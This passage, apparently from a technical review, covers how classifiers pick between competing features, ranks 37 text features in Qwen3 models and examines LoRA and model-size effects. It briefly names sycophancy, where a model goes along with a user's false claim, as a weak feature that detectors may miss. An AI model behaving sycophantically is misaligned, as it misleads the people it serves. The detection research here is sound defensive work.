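A small training set can therefore make a classifier more or less likely to use the target feature, depending on the distractor. Someone who doesn't know which distractors a dataset contains, or how complex they are, can't tell from the formula whether to collect more of the same data. Adding counterexamples is safer, because they make the distractor a worse predictor whether it is simple or complex.

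### Rival explanations and limits of the compression account

The high correlation doesn't prove that networks minimise the total number of bits needed to encode the labels. A simpler rule might fit nearly as well: a network relies on whichever feature currently lets it predict the label more accurately. Suppose that encoding each label takes 0.5 bits throughout using the distractor, while using the target it takes 1 bit for the first 5,000 examples and nothing after that. The network should switch to the target at 5,000 examples under the simpler rule, but at 10,000 under the compression account, when both totals are 5,000 bits.

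Both rules predict a later switch when the target is harder, so both could correlate well with the observations. In the coloured-digit test, the predicted and observed sizes were also nearly equal, which favours the compression account. A direct comparison of the two rules would be stronger evidence.

The theory predicts an abrupt switch because its candidate models use entirely separate features. The real networks changed gradually, and near the switching point they probably used some of each feature. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary tasks have many features that each partly predict the label and may be hard to separate, in which case there may be no single dominant feature whose switching point one could predict.

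The evidence also comes from only one type of small network and 32 × 32 pixel images, because every point on a feature's cost curve requires training another network from scratch, which is expensive.

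## Thirty-seven text features ranked by strength

Researchers can predict the result of a contest between features by measuring one feature in bits. They can also run many contests and infer each feature's strength from the results, much as chess organisations calculate players' ratings from their games. In 2026 a researcher did this for 37 text features, using an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to run the experiments. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

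### Spanish code against English prose

In one contest, the competing features were a passage's language and whether it contained computer code. Every training passage was either Spanish with code, which had the label X, or English without code, which had the label Y. The training set was therefore confounded. The researcher then tested the classifier on the two combinations it had never seen:

| Test passage | Answer that follows language | Answer that follows code |
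|---|---|---|
| Spanish prose | X | Y |
| English code | Y | X |

The fine-tuned model classified passages by language. Its prompt contained the passage, a statement that the passage belonged to category X or Y, and a request for a single letter, with no hint about what the categories meant. Training adjusted all of the model's weights to make the correct letter more likely.

The researcher also trained two linear probes. One used the activations averaged over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the passage. The other used only the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

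Claude Haiku 4.5, another language model, wrote each passage from a topic and a value for both features. Both classes covered the same topics, so a passage about checking whether a string is a palindrome could appear with or without code. A short program added mechanical features such as capital letters, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked that each passage had the intended values. Irrelevant properties don't seem to explain the results. Passage length predicted contest winners with a score of 0.53, and topic and paragraph layout with 0.50, which is chance.

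The other features included the density of numbers and whether a passage told a story, gave harmful advice, or contained the planted word "walnut". Thirty-seven features make 666 pairs, and 663 of these allowed all four combinations of feature values. The researcher trained classifiers on each of these 663 pairs both ways round (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), which made 1,326 contests.

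### The margin of a contest

Accuracy on conflict items can't distinguish a narrow win from an overwhelming one if the classifier follows the same feature every time. The study used log-odds instead. If the model gives an answer the probability p, the log-odds of that answer are

ln(p / (1 − p))

in units called nats. They are 0 at a probability of 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. A feature's margin over its rival is the log-odds of the answer that follows it, averaged over the two held-out combinations.

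Suppose a model answers X for Spanish prose with a probability of 99.3%, which is 5 nats in favour of language, and Y for English code with a probability of 95.3%, which is 3 nats in favour of language. Language's margin is the average, 4 nats. The difference between 5 and 3 could come from a lean of 1 nat towards the letter X on every passage. This lean would raise the figure for Spanish prose and lower the figure for English code by the same amount, so it cancels in the average. Si and colleagues balanced their two kinds of conflict item for the same reason, but with log-odds the cancellation is exact. In the real contests, the two combinations differed by a median of 1.3 nats.

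### One strength per feature

The central claim of the study is that each feature A has a single strength, s_A, and that

margin of A over B ≈ s_A − s_B

For example, if the strengths were 12 for language, 4 for code and −6 for lying, the predicted margins would be 8 nats for language over code, 10 for code over lying, and 18 for language over lying. Adding the same constant to all three strengths would not change these predictions, so only the differences between strengths are meaningful. The researcher found the strengths by least squares, which minimizes the total squared error of the predicted margins.

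The model has to account for 663 margins with 37 strengths, so it could easily have failed. To test it, the researcher left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the other pairs, and predicted the missing margin.

| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance in margins explained (R²) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| A beats C, given that A beats B and B beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

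If the contests were decided at random, the figure in the last row would be 50%. The features could also have beaten each other in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, and then no list of strengths would have worked. The additive model is slightly off at large differences in strength, where the actual margins bend away from the straight line, especially for the probe.

The strengths come from the outcomes of contests between features, so it is circular to say that language beat code because it is stronger. The circularity is milder than in a single cue-conflict test, because we can use a feature's results against other features to predict how it will do against one it hasn't faced. We can't make such predictions for a thirty-eighth feature until it has been in at least one contest.

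### Why a probe's margin follows squared shifts

The researcher could explain the feature strengths for the probe without using any contest results. A feature's shift, δ, is the average activations of passages that have the feature minus the average of those that lack it, with the other feature balanced so that it cancels. The shift has a direction and a length, ‖δ‖.

Now suppose that the two features simply add up. A passage's activations are then

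m + ½aδ_A + ½bδ_B

where m is a baseline, a is +1 if the passage has feature A and −1 if it doesn't, and b does the same for feature B. In a confounded training set, one class has both features and the other has neither, so the class averages are m + ½(δ_A + δ_B) and m − ½(δ_A + δ_B). A simple probe scores a passage by how far it lies along the line between those averages, which points in the direction δ_A + δ_B.

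A conflict item with A but not B has activations m + ½(δ_A − δ_B). Measured from the baseline, its score is

½(δ_A + δ_B) · (δ_A − δ_B) = ½(‖δ_A‖² − ‖δ_B‖²)

The products that mix the two shifts cancel, even when the shifts point in similar directions. This leaves a difference between two numbers that each depend on only one feature, as the additive model requires. A shift of length 3 gives a strength of 4.5 and a shift of length 2 gives a strength of 2, so the first feature is stronger by 2.5. Strength depends on the squared length of the shift for the same reason as in the two-input linear model.

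This is exact for a classifier that chooses the nearer class average and approximate for the heavily regularised probe in the experiments. With the probe, the size of a feature's shift still described its strength well, even for odd features such as leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits (4 for a, 3 for e).

Averaging over the passage favors features that appear throughout it. Capital letters change the activations at every token, while a planted word directly changes them at only one. If the change per token is the same and the passage has 200 tokens, the planted word's shift is 1/200 as long as the capitals' shift, and its strength is 1/40,000 as great. The gap is smaller in real models because the planted word also affects the activations at later tokens.

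### Where fine-tuning departs from the probe

After fine-tuning, planted words, fixed phrases and similar marks were much stronger than expected from their averaged shifts. The researcher could not establish the cause. Fine-tuning may use attention, which carries information from one position in a text to another, so a mark that occurs only once could influence the answer without changing the average much.

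Some of the evidence supports this. The rank correlation between the features' fine-tuning strengths and their shifts was 0.63 when the shifts were averaged over the passage, but 0.85 when they were measured at the last token of the prompt, where any information carried forward by attention has to arrive. The pattern was similar in three larger models, where probes on last-token activations correlated with Qwen3-1.7B's fine-tuning ranking at 0.86 to 0.89, and probes on averaged activations at 0.65 to 0.71.

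Because the shifts can be measured before fine-tuning, the figure of 0.85 means that they allow a fairly good guess at which of two features the model will use after fine-tuning. Hermann and Lampinen's decodability measurements allowed the same kind of forecast, but they covered two contests between three features.

The probe and fine-tuning rankings agree less well, with a correlation of 0.63. In an earlier round with 21 features, the correlation was 0.87. The features added later included more planted marks and features related to AI safety, where the two methods differ most. So the agreement depends heavily on which features are ranked.

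### Leetspeak near the top, lying near the bottom

Leetspeak and language were among the strongest features. Both change nearly every word of a passage. The weakest features included lying, harmful advice, the writer's references to being an AI, and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim instead of correcting it).

Lying was a weak feature even when the lies were absurd. One contest between lying and emotional tone used a passage in which every sentence was false. It explained in a flat tone that an Emperor Neptune VII had installed clockwork engines under the Atlantic in 1812 to drive the tides. The classifier favoured the label that matched the flat tone by 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1. For an emotional but accurate passage about the human skeleton, it also favoured the label that matched the tone, by 10.4 nats.

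This is a problem for anyone who wants a classifier to detect such behaviour in AI systems. In the researcher's example, a developer's only samples of sycophancy come from conversations in which the user wanted validation. The resulting classifier might detect users who want validation and miss sycophantic answers to anyone else.

A low strength, however, could mean either that the model can learn the feature but tends to use others instead, or that it can hardly learn the feature even on its own, in which case the feature would lose every contest. Telling truth from falsehood, for example, takes knowledge of the world, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters has a limited amount. Dasgupta and colleagues' zero-shot condition would distinguish the two possibilities.

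Strength also depends on where in the network the probe is. Language was strong in the early layers and stronger in the last ones, but much weaker in the middle. Whether a passage argued for a position was weak in the early and late layers but ranked near the top in the middle ones. This fits the common view that the middle layers of a language model represent more abstract properties of a text. Lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference stayed near the bottom at every depth.

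### The same ranking in other models

The researcher repeated 100 of the contests in four larger models to see whether the ranking was specific to Qwen3-1.7B. Two belonged to the same family, and the other two, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, were trained by other developers on different text. The table gives rank correlations with the strengths in Qwen3-1.7B.

| Model | Probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
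| Qwen3-8B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.82 |

The probe rankings are almost identical, although the largest model has 19 times as many parameters as the smallest. Since a probe's strengths follow the sizes of the shifts, the relative sizes of the shifts must be similar across these models. The fine-tuning rankings vary more, and their confidence intervals are wide, so the order of the four models in the last column may not be reliable.

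The researcher also tested the safety-related features against others in a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. After fine-tuning, every safety-related feature was stronger than in the small model. Harmful advice gained a lot and became more competitive, while the other safety-related features gained less and mostly remained weak.

Changing the training objective made little difference. In one check, the researcher trained models to behave differently on the two classes, for example cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other. On conflict items, the behaviour followed the same feature as the X-or-Y answer in every well-separated pair. The average was +0.81 on a scale where +1 means the behaviour always follows that feature and 0 means the two are unrelated. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, gave +0.80. The figure was +0.83 when the trained behaviour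 was refusing a request and +0.60 when it was expressing caution.

These checks on behaviour and preferences used the earlier list of 21 features, on which the probe and fine-tuning rankings also agreed more closely, so they may make the ranking look more general than it is. The match was weaker when the model was given labelled examples in the prompt instead of being trained, with a correlation of about 0.63 over 32 pairs and margins about a sixth as large. At this size, the model could barely do the task that way.

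### Naming the feature and making it more intense

A developer who knows which feature should win can describe it in the prompt. In one version of the experiment, the model still trained on confounded passages, but the prompt described the intended feature, such as how many specific figures a passage contains, and told the model to ignore everything else. Compared with a neutral prompt, this description moved the fine-tuned model towards the named feature in the large majority of the 1,326 conditions. It usually did so when the named feature had been losing, which is the case that matters in practice. In the 27-billion-parameter model, it worked even for lying. A few of the strongest features lost ground when the prompt named them, perhaps because they had little left to gain.

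The same description barely affected a probe on the averaged activations, even though it came before the passage and could have influenced the activations at every later token. The description evidently changes how the model answers more than how it represents the passage. The researcher concludes that a fine-tuned classifier may be easier to steer than a probe when developers can't remove a confound from their data.

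Making the losing feature more intense produced a similar pattern. For lying, this meant using passages in which every sentence was a dramatic falsehood, like the one about the tides. Fine-tuning margins moved towards the losing feature by 3.7 nats on average, with a larger shift in close contests (6.7 nats) than in well-separated ones (2.2 nats). The change reversed the result in 58% of near ties, but the winner stayed the same in decisive contests, where margins were 10 to 30 nats.

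Probe margins changed by only 0.22 nats, and the winner changed in one of 663 contests. If a probe's strength is the squared length of the shift in average activations, then a passage full of lies must shift them barely more than a passage with a few lies does.

### Counterexamples and a third combination

Adding counterexamples can also help a classifier use the weaker feature. The researcher found that their number matters, not their share of the training set.

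Marty and colleagues' compression account would predict this, although the study didn't test it. A model that relies on the distractor needs extra bits for its mistakes, and the total depends mostly on how many it makes. The next table applies their formula for a distractor's excess bits to three training sets.

| Training examples | Counterexamples | Share | Total excess bits |
|---|---|---|---|
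| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 81 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 114 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 808 |

Ten counterexamples penalize the distractor about as much in the large set as in the small one. If counterexamples instead remain 1% of the data in the larger set, the penalty is ten times as large.

A developer can also add a third combination of features. If code is the target, the training set might contain Spanish code (X), English prose (Y) and English code (X), leaving out only Spanish prose. This is Dasgupta and colleagues' partial-exposure condition with different features.

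Across the 663 pairs, the third combination shifted nearly every result 10 to 20 nats towards the weaker feature, and the classifier got the missing combination right in 69% of cases. It failed systematically once the gap in strength passed about 12.7 nats. This is roughly what the additive model predicts, because a shift of 10 to 20 nats can't reverse a gap much larger than that. Most of the failures involved lying and other safety-related behaviours. When the competing feature was a change to the whole text, such as leetspeak, the extra passages hardly helped.

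A classifier that fails here may have learned a combined rule rather than relying on language alone. The rule "X if the passage is Spanish or contains code" fits all three combinations but gets Spanish prose wrong. Dasgupta and colleagues would count using this rule as exemplar propensity. Stronger evidence for the target would help if the classifier relied on language alone, but only examples of Spanish prose would rule out the combined rule.

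### Contests that a single ranking gets wrong

The fine-tuned model usually learned the same feature regardless of which values were paired in training, but there were clear exceptions, so not every feature has a single strength. The model learned mood when one class was confident and happy and the other was hedged and sad, but it learned confidence when the classes were confident and sad against hedged and happy. Reversing the pairing also changed which feature the model learned when sycophancy was paired with hedging or with the use of parentheses.

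These reversals happened almost only with fine-tuning. The derivation for probes shows why a probe should not produce them. When the pairing is reversed, the probe's direction becomes δ_A − δ_B and the conflict items lie along δ_A + δ_B, so the product stays the same. Fine-tuning changes the activations themselves, so the mixed terms may no longer cancel. Reversals were more common when the two features' shifts pointed in related directions, but some strongly related pairs showed none, and the researcher found no rule that predicted which pairs would reverse.

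When two features were nearly tied, retraining on the same data sometimes produced a different winner. About 40% of the fine-tuning runs on evenly matched features ended with a model that confidently gave the same letter for nearly every passage and so used neither feature. Such a model has a margin near zero because its lean towards one letter cancels out. If the researcher identified near ties by their measured margins, some of them may have been failed training runs rather than evenly matched features.

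The ranking also worked less well when six features competed at once. The probe and fine-tuning agreed only partly, and how much they agreed depended on which layer the probe used. Ordinary data contains far more than two features that correlate with the label, so this exception may limit the ranking's practical use more than the others do.

### Doubts about experiments that an AI ran

A human designed the experiments and wrote up the results, but AI systems wrote most of the code and ran it. The researcher spent about 160 hours on the project and reports that the AI often misinterpreted instructions. The researcher thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that the automated system made the project slower than an ordinary coding agent would have.

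The checks mainly involved reading the AI's reports to see whether each design made sense, running an automated reviewer, and confirming that the published code reproduced a sample of the results. Nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story around an 80% chance of being right. The write-up shows signs of the haste. It describes the comparison across models as covering all 37 features in one place and the original 21 in another.

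The researcher's largest worry is the generated text, because errors in it could distort the ranking. A program turns letters into digits without mistakes, so leetspeak predicted every training label. For features such as lying or sycophancy, one language model had to judge how to write text with the feature, and another had to judge whether the feature was there. If both sometimes erred, those features had lower predictivity than leetspeak, which would partly explain why they look weak.

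The intensity experiment suggests that such errors aren't the main cause, because lying still lost its decisive contests when the text was as plainly false as a page about clockwork tides. But the experiment doesn't rule out other problems with generated text. For instance, Claude Haiku might write in a slightly different style whenever it has to be sycophantic, which would make sycophancy look like a stronger feature than it is.

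### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The probe and fine-tuning rankings differ because the two methods change different things, and many developers use a third method that lies between them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. For a matrix W with m rows and n columns, the new weights are

W + AB

where A has m rows and r columns, B has r rows and n columns, and r is small. Full fine-tuning adjusts all mn numbers in the matrix, while LoRA trains only r(m + n). With 4,096 rows and columns and an r of 16, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The added part can respond to at most r independent patterns in its input.

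*On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares which features the two methods learn. Full fine-tuning showed a strong bias towards simple features on every task. LoRA was consistently biased towards features that were already common in the pretraining data, which the paper calls a similarity bias.

Earlier comparisons make this plausible. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that models trained with LoRA forget less of what they learned earlier and stay closer to the original model than fully fine-tuned models do, when both perform equally well on the new task. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) similarly describes LoRA changing the probabilities of individual tokens less than full fine-tuning does when models are trained to follow instructions.

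Ordinary accuracy would be a poor way to detect that two classifiers use different features. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a careful comparison in which LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by only 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. On a confounded training set, the accuracy gap could be zero even if the two classifiers gave opposite answers to every conflict item.

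The learning rate complicates any such comparison. LoRA is more sensitive to it than full fine-tuning is, and Barsbey and colleagues found that changing the learning rate alone can greatly change how much a network relies on a distractor. A fair test would therefore check whether the difference in features persists over a range of learning rates for both methods.

If the similarity bias is real, the strengths of the 37 features under full fine-tuning should change under LoRA. Leetspeak and random strings of characters are conspicuous but rare in ordinary text, so their advantage should shrink. Formal style and storytelling are common in ordinary text, so they should become stronger. This is still a prediction, because the contests used only full fine-tuning and probes. Still, any report of a feature's strength should name the training method, and a developer who ranks features with a probe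 to save compute can't assume that a LoRA classifier will favor the same ones.

Simplicity and similarity may also be hard to separate. Full fine-tuning also starts from pretrained weights, and the features the fine-tuned classifier used in the 37-feature contests followed shifts already present in the pretrained model. A feature may be quick to learn because it was common in the pretraining data. The most informative test would train the same model with both methods on contests between a simple but rare feature, such as a planted nonsense word, and a complex but common one, such as whether a passage argues for a position.

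## Whether larger models choose different features

The results on model size seem inconsistent. ResNets of very different depths and widths had much the same bias between features of faces, and the 37 text features kept nearly the same order in language models of up to 32 billion parameters. But deeper fully connected networks relied more on an amplified distractor. These findings are easier to reconcile if we split the question of whether size matters into three.

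- Does size change the order of preference, so that a small network follows colour and a large one follows shape?
- Does it change how far the winner dominates? A small network might follow colour on 70% of conflict items and a large one on 95%.
- Does it make a hard feature learnable, when a small network can't pick it up even without competition?

Accuracy on conflict items reflects all three. If it rises with model size, the larger model may have a stronger bias towards the target, or it may just be better at recognising it. Training each model on the target alone would help distinguish these explanations, but studies of model size rarely do this.

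### Accidental correlations in the Tülu 3 assistants

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by post-training it, usually on examples of good answers collected from many datasets. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied the accidental correlations in such collections. They worked mostly with Tülu 3, an assistant the research institute Ai2 built from Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Ai2 published the post-training data, including about 940,000 examples for the supervised stage, so outsiders can search it for the source of an odd habit.

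Murray and colleagues wrote one program to find such habits. A language model writes prompts that combine up to five attributes, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "is about cars". The assistant answers, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for a particular fault, such as code that nobody asked for. The next round is then more likely to use attributes from high-scoring prompts.

Another program traces a model's behavior to its training data. A language model first describes each training prompt and each training answer with ten attributes. The program then takes an attribute of the faulty answer, finds the 1,000 most similar attributes among the training answers, and counts the attributes that their prompts share. When the attribute was unrequested code, 831 of the 1,000 matches had prompts in highly formal language. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data,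 and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

A count like this only shows a correlation in the data. To test whether the model had learned it, the researchers added the suspected trigger to ordinary prompts and measured how much more often the behaviour appeared. For example, they suspected that Tülu 3 had learned to give short answers in Malay, so they translated simple English questions into Malay. When asked in English how many planets the solar system has, the model named all eight and added a note about Pluto, but in Malay it gave only the number.

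The researchers also tested causes by changing the training data and retraining the model. More than 100,000 training examples pair a two-part maths question with an answer ending "I hope it is correct". When the researchers removed the phrase from those examples, the retrained model never used it.

Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same supervised examples. Murray and colleagues compared three habits across them: giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian, leaving out an opening such as "Sure, here is the code" when the prompt contained the phrase "Write a Python function", and changing the format of a maths solution depending on whether the question came with a character's backstory. All three sizes had clearly learned the correlations. The 8-billion-parameter model followed them most consistently, but the researchers saw no obvious trend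 and concluded that size has no large effect on this kind of learning.

A fifty-fold increase in parameters did not remove the habits. This is evidence that learned correlations persist, but it doesn't show which of two competing features a model would choose. Nobody measured how easy the phrase "Write a Python function" is to learn compared with a rival feature, and it is hard to say what the rival would be, since no intended feature of the prompt determines when to skip the opening. The measure also subtracts how often a model shows the behaviour without the trigger, so a model that already gives brief answers in English has less room to become briefer in Malay.

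The same data may also affect larger and smaller models differently. After the supervised stage, Ai2 trained the models on preferences and then by reinforcement learning. In the smallest model, these stages strengthened some habits and weakened others, in ways that Murray and colleagues couldn't predict. Ai2's *tulu 3 405B* reports that reinforcement learning improved mathematics more in the largest model than in the two smaller ones.

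### One sentence pattern for each kind of fact

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, came closer to making two features compete. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on the same 21,606 examples, each linking a pair of names such as Paris and France. Each kind of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech, so statements about countries followed one pattern and statements about genres another. The wording was neutral, such as "X is associated with Y", so the sentence pattern was a clue to the kind of answer.

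The researchers then changed the sentences and measured how often the models still gave the right name. The figures are percentages for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Parameters | Usual pattern | Pattern from another kind of fact | Usual pattern with antonyms | Reworded sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93 | 42 | 90 | 53 |
| 7 billion | 92 | 51 | 90 | 75 |
| 13 billion | 94 | 40 | 93 | 84 |

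The models lost 51, 41 and 54 percentage points of accuracy when the pattern was borrowed from another kind of fact, so reliance on the pattern did not decrease with model size. Antonyms, which reversed the meaning of the sentence, made almost no difference. A model that had only memorised that Paris goes with France would also be unaffected by the antonyms, but it wouldn't lose so much accuracy when only the pattern changed.

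The last column does change with model size. Larger models were much better at answering when a sentence had the same meaning but a new structure, so they coped better without the familiar pattern. But a misleading pattern still hurt them about as much as it hurt smaller models.

### Networks large enough to memorise the exceptions

In an influential earlier paper, *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) suggested that making a model larger could do harm. They studied overparameterised networks, which have more than enough parameters to classify every training example correctly. They gave the exceptions extra weight in training, so that each combination of target and distractor counted equally.

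For CelebA, the target was hair colour, the distractor was sex, and the models were ResNets with widths from 1 to 96. Error on the worst group, meaning the combination of hair colour and sex with the highest error, was 25.6% for the narrowest network and rose above 60% for networks wide enough to fit all the training pictures. For Waterbirds, the models were linear classifiers trained on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of the outputs of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18. The best classifier used 90 combinations and had a worst-group error of 26.6%. Among classifiers large enough to fit every training picture, the lowest worst-group error was 42.4%. Average error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

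A small network can't memorise individual pictures, so if it follows the distractor, it gets the heavily weighted exceptions wrong. It therefore has to use the target. A large network can follow the distractor and memorise the exceptions, which leaves no training error. Sagawa and colleagues propose that large networks tend towards whichever solution requires less memorising.

Their synthetic data illustrate the idea. Of the 3,000 examples, 300 were exceptions, and the distractor was so clear that a classifier using it would get only those wrong. The target was noisy, so even the best classifier using it alone would get about 16% wrong, or roughly 480 examples. Following the distractor therefore leaves fewer examples to memorise. If half of the examples were exceptions, the distractor would leave 1,500, and on balanced data like this the large models did outperform the small ones.

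In these experiments, size changed which feature the network used. Sagawa and colleagues regard the two synthetic features as equally easy to learn and different only in noise, so ease of learning was not the cause. The effect also depended on the extra weight. Without it, error on the worst combination was high at every size. A confounded training set would also have no exceptions to memorise.

The trend reversed when Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the CelebA pictures, with equal numbers of each combination. Larger networks then did better on the worst combination as well as on average. One overparameterised network had an error of 15.1% on the worst combination, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the pictures.

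Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, followed this up with ordinary training, in which every example has the same weight. They varied depth and width separately, in several image networks and in BERT. Larger models did no worse on the worst combination, but they also did no better when training started from random weights. Among pretrained models, larger ones did steadily better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a task that involves judging how two sentences relate. Going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 lowered the worst-combination error on Waterbirds by about 18%. On the face tasks, size made little difference.

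The larger pretrained networks probably already had better features for telling birds apart, which would make the target easier for them to learn. Pham and colleagues leave the role of pretraining to future work.

### Shape preference in a 22-billion-parameter network

One very large image model did reverse the usual preference for texture over shape. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, tested their model on Geirhos and colleagues' images, in which shape and texture conflict. Of the model's decisions that matched either the shape or the texture, 87% matched the shape, compared with 20% to 30% for most image models at the time and 96% for people.

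The models also differed in their training data. The large model trained on about 4 billion labelled images before its fine-tuning on ImageNet, whereas many of the models with a strong texture preference had trained on ImageNet alone. Dehghani and colleagues didn't separate the effects of size and data on shape and texture preference, but they partly did so for another task, estimating distances in street scenes. Their model beat a predecessor with 4 billion parameters that had trained on the same images, so size helped. The predecessor beat a still smaller model that had trained on fewer images, and they attribute that improvement to the data.

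Comparisons among smaller models give little reason to think that the number of parameters alone explains shape preference. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021) found no relationship between the two. One small transformer chose shape 29% of the time and ResNet-50 26%, although ResNet-50 had about five times as many parameters. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) tested ResNets trained on the same large collection of images, and their results on these conflict pictures didn't follow the order of their sizes either.

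How a model is trained also affects which features it uses. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) reports that two architectures relied more on shape, by 7% and 12%, when they were trained on captioned images with CLIP instead of on category labels. The training data differed as well as the method, so the method alone may not explain the increase.

Transformers of different sizes may also divide pictures into patches of different sizes. According to *FlexiViT* (2022), larger patches raise the share of shape decisions, mainly by making the model worse at recognising texture. Patch size could therefore distort some comparisons, but it can't explain the 87%, since the 22-billion-parameter model used small patches of 14 × 14 pixels.

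### Holding data or compute fixed

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples processed. A 405-billion-parameter model trained on the same examples as an 8-billion-parameter one uses about 50 times as much compute. With the same compute, it can process only about a fiftieth as many examples, and the coloured-digit experiments showed that the size of the training set can determine which feature a network uses. No experiment on ordinary networks can therefore change model size alone. The Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 comparisons, and those by Pham and colleagues, fixed the supervised or fine-tuning data and let compute rise.

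The effects of data and model size are easier to separate in a large collection of models. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match pictures with text, without training them further. Besides ImageNet and CelebA, they used UrbanCars, in which a model has to tell city cars from country cars. Each UrbanCars picture has two distractors, a background and an object such as a traffic light or a cow.

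| | ImageNet, average accuracy | CelebA, worst combination | UrbanCars, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation with size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change from a larger model, in percentage points | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

The last row comes from 11 groups of models. Models within a group differed only in size and had the same training data, model family, resolution and patches. The UrbanCars results behind the 4.2-point fall are mixed. Accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, and in one series of three models it went from 82.4% to 34.4% and then to 50.4%. The comparisons also overlap because they include every pair of sizes within a group. The correlation also depends on prompt wording, and rose from 0.05 to 0.19 with a different set of prompts.

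In the UrbanCars pictures, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both distractors agreed with the car, but 0.16 when both conflicted with it. The correlation between training-set size and accuracy was almost the same in the two cases, at 0.53 and 0.54. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models become better at exploiting context, which helps only when the context is right.

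They also found that models trained on one curated dataset, DFNDR-2B, averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars combination, against 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. They attribute the whole gap to curation, which probably overstates its effect. Models trained on DFN-2B, which uses the same filtering method without DFNDR-2B's further treatment, averaged only 62.8%.

Extra parameters may also help more when they are split among separate models. Yunis found that ensembles of small language models did better than larger single models on data unlike their training data. Attempts to make the members of an ensemble learn different features had worked for images but gave no further improvement for language.

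### Distractors that small models miss

Larger models can also do worse because they detect a distractor that smaller ones miss. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger language models perform worse. In hindsight neglect, one of the 11 winning tasks, the prompt contains examples of bets, each labeled by whether it was worth taking. Every good bet in the examples wins and every bad one loses, so the odds and the outcome always agree. The final question is a conflict item, such as a good bet that lost.

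A model too small to find any pattern in the examples will guess, and be right about half the time. A larger one may learn to judge by the outcome and score below chance, and a still larger one may work out the odds and score well. Accuracy would then fall as the distractor became learnable and rise again as the target did. The contest's organisers found that some downward trends reversed at larger sizes. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) reported that larger models were more likely to exploit shortcuts in their prompts, and that models could pick up a shortcut that appeared in only one example.

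Two years later, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, which can reason at length before they answer, on the contest's tasks. On hindsight neglect and a similar task with misleading examples, most of the models were almost always right, however long they reasoned. These models were also trained very differently from those of 2023, so the improvement can't be attributed to size alone.
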